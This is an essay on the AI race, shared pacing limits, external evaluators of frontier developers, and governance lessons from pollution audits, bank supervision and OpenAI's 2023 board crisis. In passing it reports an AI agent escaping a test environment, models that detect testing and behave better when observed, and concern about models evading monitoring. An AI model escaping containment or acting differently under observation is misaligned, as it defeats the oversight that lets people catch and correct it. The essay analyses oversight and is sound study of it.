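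The founders had other motives. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and a nonprofit to own the technology for the good of the world. A November 2015 plan, which OpenAI has published, would have required the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers were to have "significant financial upside". Also, distrust of Google gave people a reason to build AI only if they thought, as Altman did, that nobody could stop its development.

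The founders soon came to distrust one another. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives worried in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator". He left after they refused to give him more control, and later founded a competitor, xAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

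Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The notes from OpenAI that the New Yorker used suggest that Amodei already distrusted Altman, but they cannot establish how much this contributed to the split. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes broader aims. He hoped AI would cure diseases, feared that holding back would leave it to authoritarian powers, and wanted to show that a careful company could succeed commercially.

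OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted a more careful developer, so each group added another company to the race.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how rivalry could make AI more dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

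A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The e stands for enmity, which is how much worse a rival's success is for the team than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

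(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins. If it leads the second team by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/e. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking it. A lead of 0.2 therefore allows a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1, and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5.

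The table applies the paper's formulas with µ set to 1, so the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as the difference between full precautions and none. The last three columns show the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
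| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These results illustrate what makes the race more or less dangerous, but they are not forecasts. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The risk also falls when capability matters more to winning (a higher µ), because teams gain less from skimping on safety. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks.

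Enmity is not quite the same as distrust, because a company can believe everything a rival says and still dislike its aims. But Musk's fear of a dictatorship, which would count as high enmity, came from distrust of what DeepMind would do with its power.

Distrust of a rival's carefulness has a similar effect, even without enmity. Suppose a team's own safety level is 0.9 and it believes its rival's is 0.6. The team would rather win than let its rival win, because it thinks its own AI is 30 percentage points more likely to work. If each team thinks it is the more careful one, both have this reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out because their model assumes that each team correctly predicts how careful the others will be.

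They also assume that the first AI decides everything and that skimping on safety always helps a team win. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* defends something close to the second assumption, pointing out that Volkswagen remained a giant after cheating on emissions tests, as did Boeing after playing down a dangerous flaw in an aircraft. But customers want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work makes a product better. Real developers also release many models, which gives them a chance to learn from small accidents before a large one.

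Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams through mergers. The trial confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed merging in November 2023, while Altman was briefly out of his job. A merger would have left one fewer competitor but concentrated more power in one company, as OpenAI's founders had feared would happen with Google.

### When slowing down pays

A simpler game shows how distrust can keep two companies racing when both would rather slow down. Each must choose without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs to one of them, which are invented, are:

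| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow down, because they then have time to make their AI safe. A company that slows down alone does worst, because it loses its position and the other company builds dangerous AI anyway.

Let p be the probability that the other company slows. Slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to slow would expect 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it would race. If its rival is equally unsure, both race and get 2 when they could have had 4, although neither wanted to race while the other slowed.

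Inspection can change this even without penalties. If inspectors would quickly detect a rival that was still racing, a company that slowed alone could speed up again before it fell far behind. Suppose this raises the payoff from slowing alone from 0 to 1.5. The expected payoff from slowing is then 4p + 1.5(1 − p), which is better than racing whenever p is above one-third. The company that is 60% sure its rival will slow now expects a payoff of 3 from slowing, so it slows.

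Agreement is harder with more companies. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is only 66%. Without inspection, that is too low if one company that keeps racing can spoil the result.

### Companies that want to race

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks this kind of game misdescribes AI. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said too many developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care about them. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, these developers would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit. He thought if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would probably be worse off.

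His objection amounts to changing the payoffs. The table compares the company in the game above with two less cooperative ones.

| Outcome for the company | Willing to slow if others do | Tempted to cheat | Wants to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It races while the other slows | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It slows alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company that is tempted to cheat faces a prisoner's dilemma. It races whatever it expects its rival to do, so more trust would not change its behaviour. But it prefers both companies slowing to both racing, so it would accept a limit enforced on everyone. The company that wants to race would oppose even an enforced limit. A penalty of more than 1 point would be enough to stop the tempted company from racing when its rival slows, while stopping the company that wants to race would take a penalty of more than 2 points.

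One such company can also keep racing a company that would otherwise be willing to slow down. If the willing company is sure its rival will race, it gets 2 from racing and 0 from slowing, or 1.5 from slowing with inspection. Inspectors could confirm that the rival is racing, but slowing would still be the worse choice. This supports Karnofsky's view that governments must play an important part, since only they can penalize a company that never agreed to the rule.

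Karnofsky has an obvious interest in the argument, as he acknowledges. He is married to Anthropic's president, and his account of competitors justifies his employer's decision to keep up with them. That account is also his impression of their attitudes, not a measurement. Since then, OpenAI has said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A company that only wanted to race would be unlikely to do either, unless it needed the time to fix something. But both delays were short,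 and they aren't evidence about other developers. Karnofsky's argument could still hold if he is wrong about OpenAI but right about enough of the others.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to compare models that could turn a general willingness to slow down into a rule. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

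Developers would agree not to go beyond a set level of perplexity and other measurements until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example is a replacement for the current method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. He also published OpenAI's scores, while noting that they give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

Altman and Brockman backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that developers must adopt shared limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind, as a developer that slows alone does in the game. But Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without someone to check, each company would still have to guess whether the others were keeping their word.

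Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. One problem is that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns from feedback to solve problems and write code, and it can become far more capable with almost no change in loss.

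OpenAI's own models illustrate this. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives their losses along with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

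A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

His other objection is that companies could game the measure. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argued that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. For instance, it might exclude the kind of text used in the test from its training data. A company that suspected its rivals of doing this would have little reason to keep to the limit.

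Even honest companies could disagree about the numbers. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in four. If the first model treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2, even though it predicted the word no better. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and measuring perplexity per word would largely do so. Until the companies agree on a correction and a common set of test text, neither can be sure which of them a given limit would stop first.

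The proposal could still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit gave them a reason to focus on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved a great deal since. A limit on pretraining would therefore restrict more now than it would have in 2024.

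Kaplan would measure three things besides loss: a fully trained model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside inspectors working at the companies would check the figures. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They would count doubtful uses towards the limit, so a company gains little by relabelling its work.

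Any such scheme requires companies to reveal information to their competitors. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that this caution may also benefit others, since a company that learns how close its rivals are may take more risks. But rivals don't need to know how capable a company's models are to trust its restraint. An inspector could tell them only whether the company had stayed within the limit.

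### Competition law and China

Even developers that trust one another may not be free to agree on limits. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a pact to delay better products could look like one. A safety motive may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

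Each company could adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. That probably carries less legal risk than signing a pact, though a court might still infer an agreement if the companies had negotiated the limit first. Altman has connected the proposal to the White House accord, but an informal accord does not exempt its signers from competition law. Congress could exempt safety agreements. It could also set the limit itself, since companies do not conspire by obeying a law.

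An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate first, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard the agreement would be to verify. Coordination among companies can work alone only while the democratic countries keep their lead. If American companies were six months ahead and cut their speed by half while Chinese companies continued as before, the lead would be gone in a year. It would last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances, because they would slow down too.

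Theft could use up the lead much faster. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that a limit on finished models would let companies keep accumulating better training methods, and that if China stole these, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, so a theft that halved the lead would also halve the safety level.

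Distrust between the two governments also makes inspection harder to arrange, because each may suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Without inspection, the payoff from slowing alone stays near 0 in the two-player game, and each government would have to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would slow too before slowing made sense.

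## Outside inspection of AI developers

Outside inspection lets people rely less on a developer's word. Someone who wants to know whether a company ran a safety test can ask an inspector who has seen the records, instead of asking the company, which would be hurt by a bad answer. They still have to trust the inspector, but the inspector has less to lose by reporting a problem, and a second inspector can repeat the inspection.

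The benefit of inspection depends on how often the inspector exposes false claims. Suppose developers make 100 claims about their safety tests, and 70 are true. An inspector who clears every true claim and exposes 80% of the false ones would expose 24 and clear 76. An outsider who hears that a claim passed could then be 92% confident in it (70/76), up from 70%. Confidence would rise only to 80% if the inspector exposed 12 false claims, either because they could see only half of the relevant evidence or because they found 24 but cleared half of them to stay on good terms with the company.

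### From a claim to a consequence

An inspector needs a claim that evidence could prove false. "Our models are safe" is too vague, but an inspector could check "we monitored every training run since July." Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make claims this checkable. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature.

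It can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the threshold is written down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is a poor trigger for action if a skilled team with private data can say only that a model has "plausibly" crossed it.

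The inspector also needs access well before release, and to more than the finished model. Outside testers used to examine mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger may depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so an inspector who sees only a model's answers may be measuring how well it behaves under observation.

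Findings also have to reach people who can use them. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of several developers together. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the pilot was not built for "robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without the public finding out. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. These terms were still better than earlier ones, under which some of METR's reports needed company approval.

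A published finding may change nothing if nobody has the power or the will to act on it. But a weakness at an earlier stage can be worse, because the inspection may reassure people without good reason. A company that chose a vague claim for inspection, showed the inspector selected evidence and redacted the rest could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent inspection.

### Embedded evaluators

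In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

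Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on what would make such inspections credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to admit several organisations and give them the same access as senior employees who do similar work. It says companies should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should also be able to publish after a time-limited redaction process, speak directly to the company's board, and keep their funding if their findings are unflattering.

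In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

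Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment of its AI research, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also say when Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether a finding depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

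OpenAI started later than Anthropic and gave less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Team and duration | What the evaluator sees | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
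| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what its staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, some internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
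| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, it is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because outsiders have no other way to study those models.

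Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Under one limit, Apollo can publish what staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. The rule helps keep mistakes and rumours out of Apollo's reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most damaging testimony. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

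Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access he had promised. Both seem right, though OpenAI could still keep the promise, since Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

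Neither developer has to continue. OpenAI's pilots have end dates, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR in its offices.

### Can METR be independent?

METR now inspects both of the leading American developers. METR's *Updates* lists an October review that found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. It also lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so METR should be able to grow. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or from donors acting on behalf of frontier developers' employees, but it does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models.

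Amodei's proposal drew objections within days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, focuses on pay, noting that he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn far less than the employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for those employees' jobs or lack the skill to challenge their work. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from funders who have also invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to expose.

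Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts more weight on personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people in that position. He also traces some of METR's past funding, through other organisations, to a grantmaker whose main donors invested in Anthropic, and he counts the free model use as payment in kind. He doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands. METR also knows that Anthropic can ask it to leave.

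METR had already disclaimed some of the role that Gyges says it cannot fill. Its earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". This candid statement supports Gyges's point that developers should not present METR as the equivalent of a bank regulator.

METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is captive. When Anthropic planned changes to the February report that METR had criticised, METR published separate reviews of the original and updated versions and recommended that people read the review of the original. A captive inspector would probably have published only the second review. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in both the February and August reviews, and nobody yet knows how either side would behave if METR concluded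 that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

Existing rules on conflicts of interest have gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum and used by several evaluators. Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether they currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left such a job or are seeking one. One METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the October assessment. METR disclosed the talks, but could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years.

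Ties to competitors matter too. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A rival's investment and a possible sale to the company being assessed are interests that an inspector should not have, though neither shows that Goodfire's judgement is biased.

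### The Gujarat pollution audits

Economists have tested several remedies for conflicts of interest among auditors who measure pollution. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires certain high-polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator each year. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

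The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

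Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors were inventing acceptable figures.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on plants in the new one. These were the same people, so the incentives must have made much of the difference. The plants also cut their pollution moderately, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

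The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat checks. The experiment also relied on the Gujarat regulator's power to order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off, which gave owners a reason to fear an honest report.

In a second experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants and timed the extra visits at random. The plants complied with the law only slightly more often. Inspectors who chose their own targets found more of the extreme polluters, and the economists estimated that these visits increased compliance three times as much as the same number of random ones.

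### Applying the results to AI

The Gujarat auditors had a reason to please the plants that hired them, and AI evaluators have a similar reason to please developers, even when they refuse payment. An evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill may lose the access it needs to do its work. The remedy of not letting the inspected company choose its inspector should therefore work for AI developers too.

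Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and each has its own speciality. If only two could judge biological risks, a developer would have a good idea of which one would inspect it. A neutral body could still choose between them and change its choice every year or two.

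Repeat checks work best where there is a right answer. A second technician who measures the same chimney's emissions a few days later should get a similar reading. Much of what developers promise can be checked in a similar way. A second team could check whether the company ran a test before release, whether monitoring was on during a training run, or whether the company redacted a result that it should have disclosed. Repeat checks work less well for questions such as whether a model might one day deceive its makers, because two honest experts could look at the same model and disagree.

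A model may behave better when it is being measured, a problem that Gujarat's inspectors did not face with smoke. Evaluators therefore need records of what models did during ordinary internal use, when neither the model nor the staff expected an inspection. Evaluators also need good security themselves. According to METR's list of updates, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, though METR does not believe that they obtained sensitive information.

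### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Teams of American government examiners work continuously with the largest banks, often in the banks' own offices. Karpf objects that the examiners are there only because the law requires it and can impose heavy penalties. Unlike a bank, an AI developer that admits inspectors voluntarily can withdraw their access when it dislikes the findings, so the comparison makes voluntary inspection look stronger than it is.

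Even legal power has not prevented supervisors from becoming too close to banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to report on its own failures. Beim found that supervisors often deferred to the banks and hesitated to press their concerns. One interviewee said that capture, in which inspectors come to serve the interests of those they inspect, had set in within three weeks. Because the report relied on interviews, it describes a culture but cannot measure how many decisions that culture changed.

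*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides a better test. Some American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so both judge the same bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. In states where the local examiners were more lenient than the federal ones, more banks failed.

The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. This weakens Karpf's argument about the revolving door, at least for banks, though the possible pay rise from moving to industry is probably much larger in AI. The findings fit Gyges's concerns better, since an inspector who doesn't want a job can still be too lenient because they share the outlook of the people they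 inspect or have too little time to challenge them.

Bank supervision still seems to do some good. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each supervisory district, which get extra attention, with banks of similar size elsewhere that do not. The banks with more attention made less risky loans, yet grew as fast and earned as much. If AI inspection worked equally well, it might not cost developers much.

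Bank supervisors can find a problem and still fail to make the bank fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the weaknesses they had found.

### Levels of assurance

An inspection can range from a week with selected documents to years inside the company, so the public needs to know which kind took place. Accountants make a similar distinction. In a review, which gives "limited assurance", they report that they noticed nothing wrong, while in a full audit they gather enough evidence to say the accounts are fair.

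Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. Higher levels require more access and more independent checking. The highest level is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, which might be enough for an agreement between rival governments. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

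By this standard, Transluce's six-week pilot is probably near the bottom of the scale. METR's work at Anthropic is somewhat higher because it is continuous and the access is broader, but it is still not close to the top. A level describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, so a company could earn a high one and still get a terrible report. Developers will be tempted to advertise the level as if it were a safety grade, and the auditors should object when they do.

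### What a better system would look like

The evidence from Gujarat favours a system in which developers neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. A law could require each frontier developer to pay a fee, which a public body would use to hire evaluators. This would ease Karpf's dilemma about pay, since evaluators could earn competitive salaries without relying on Anthropic or its investors. Banks already pay compulsory fees to one of their federal regulators. Donations give METR some of the same independence, but donors can lose interest or have investments of their own.

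Evaluators should choose what to investigate, as the more successful inspectors in Gujarat did, and a second organisation should repeat a random part of their work. The lead evaluator at each company should change every few years. Some of the team should stay on, because an entirely new team would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

Nobody should assess a company while discussing a job there. Under American law, senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving the job before they can work for a bank they recently supervised, and a similar rule would suit AI evaluators. OpenAI's protocols already mention cooling-off periods. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would be impractical because so few other people have the necessary skills, but evaluators can disclose past jobs and avoid assessing their former teams' work.

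Developers will always have some legitimate reasons to redact parts of an evaluation report, so the evaluator should be free to say what kind of evidence is missing and whether its conclusion depends on that evidence, as METR and Transluce can. The complete report should also go to someone outside the company who has the power to act on it. OpenAI's arrangement sends it to a committee of the foundation that controls the company, which is better than sending it only to managers but does not inform the government.

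Developers could adopt several of these measures without a law. They could publish their contracts with evaluators, agree not to end an inspection early without a public reason, and let evaluators report unsettled disputes to a regulator. In November Amodei called for legislation that would include audits and embedded evaluators. A legal duty would matter most for access that a company can now withdraw. To avoid what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, the law should also set a deadline for fixing each serious problem and specify what the developer must stop doing if it misses it.

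## Company structures meant to make promises binding

An AI developer's leaders can mean a promise when they make it and still have strong reasons to break it later. Suppose a company promises in January to hold back any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons. The promise doesn't affect sales until October, when the company's best model narrowly fails. Holding the model back for three months would cost $5 billion in sales, and a competitor is about to release a similar one. The executives who made the promise may sincerely decide that the test was too strict.

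Some developers have set up boards, trusts and legal duties to make the company keep its promises at such moments. These structures work only if someone other than the executives has the power to stop the release, enough information to know when to stop it, and the will to do so when it is expensive. An outside evaluator who has seen the failed test but can only write a report lacks power, while a director who can forbid the release but hears only the chief executive's summary lacks information. A large investor might have both but lack the will to give up the $5 billion.

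### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the business in which Microsoft and others had invested. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and the investors had no seats. The six board members were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

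On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive. They wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of Altman's dismissal shortly before the public did. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so the staff stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

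Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined.

The law firm WilmerHale then investigated, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Two months later, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Both accounts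 could be true, because directors can stop trusting an executive who misinforms them about safety without thinking that any particular product is unsafe.

If Toner is right, the board's first problem was unreliable information. Directors can't judge whether a release is safe if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, and these directors had no staff of their own to check it. They then did not tell employees their reasons, so employees had to choose between a popular leader and an unexplained accusation.

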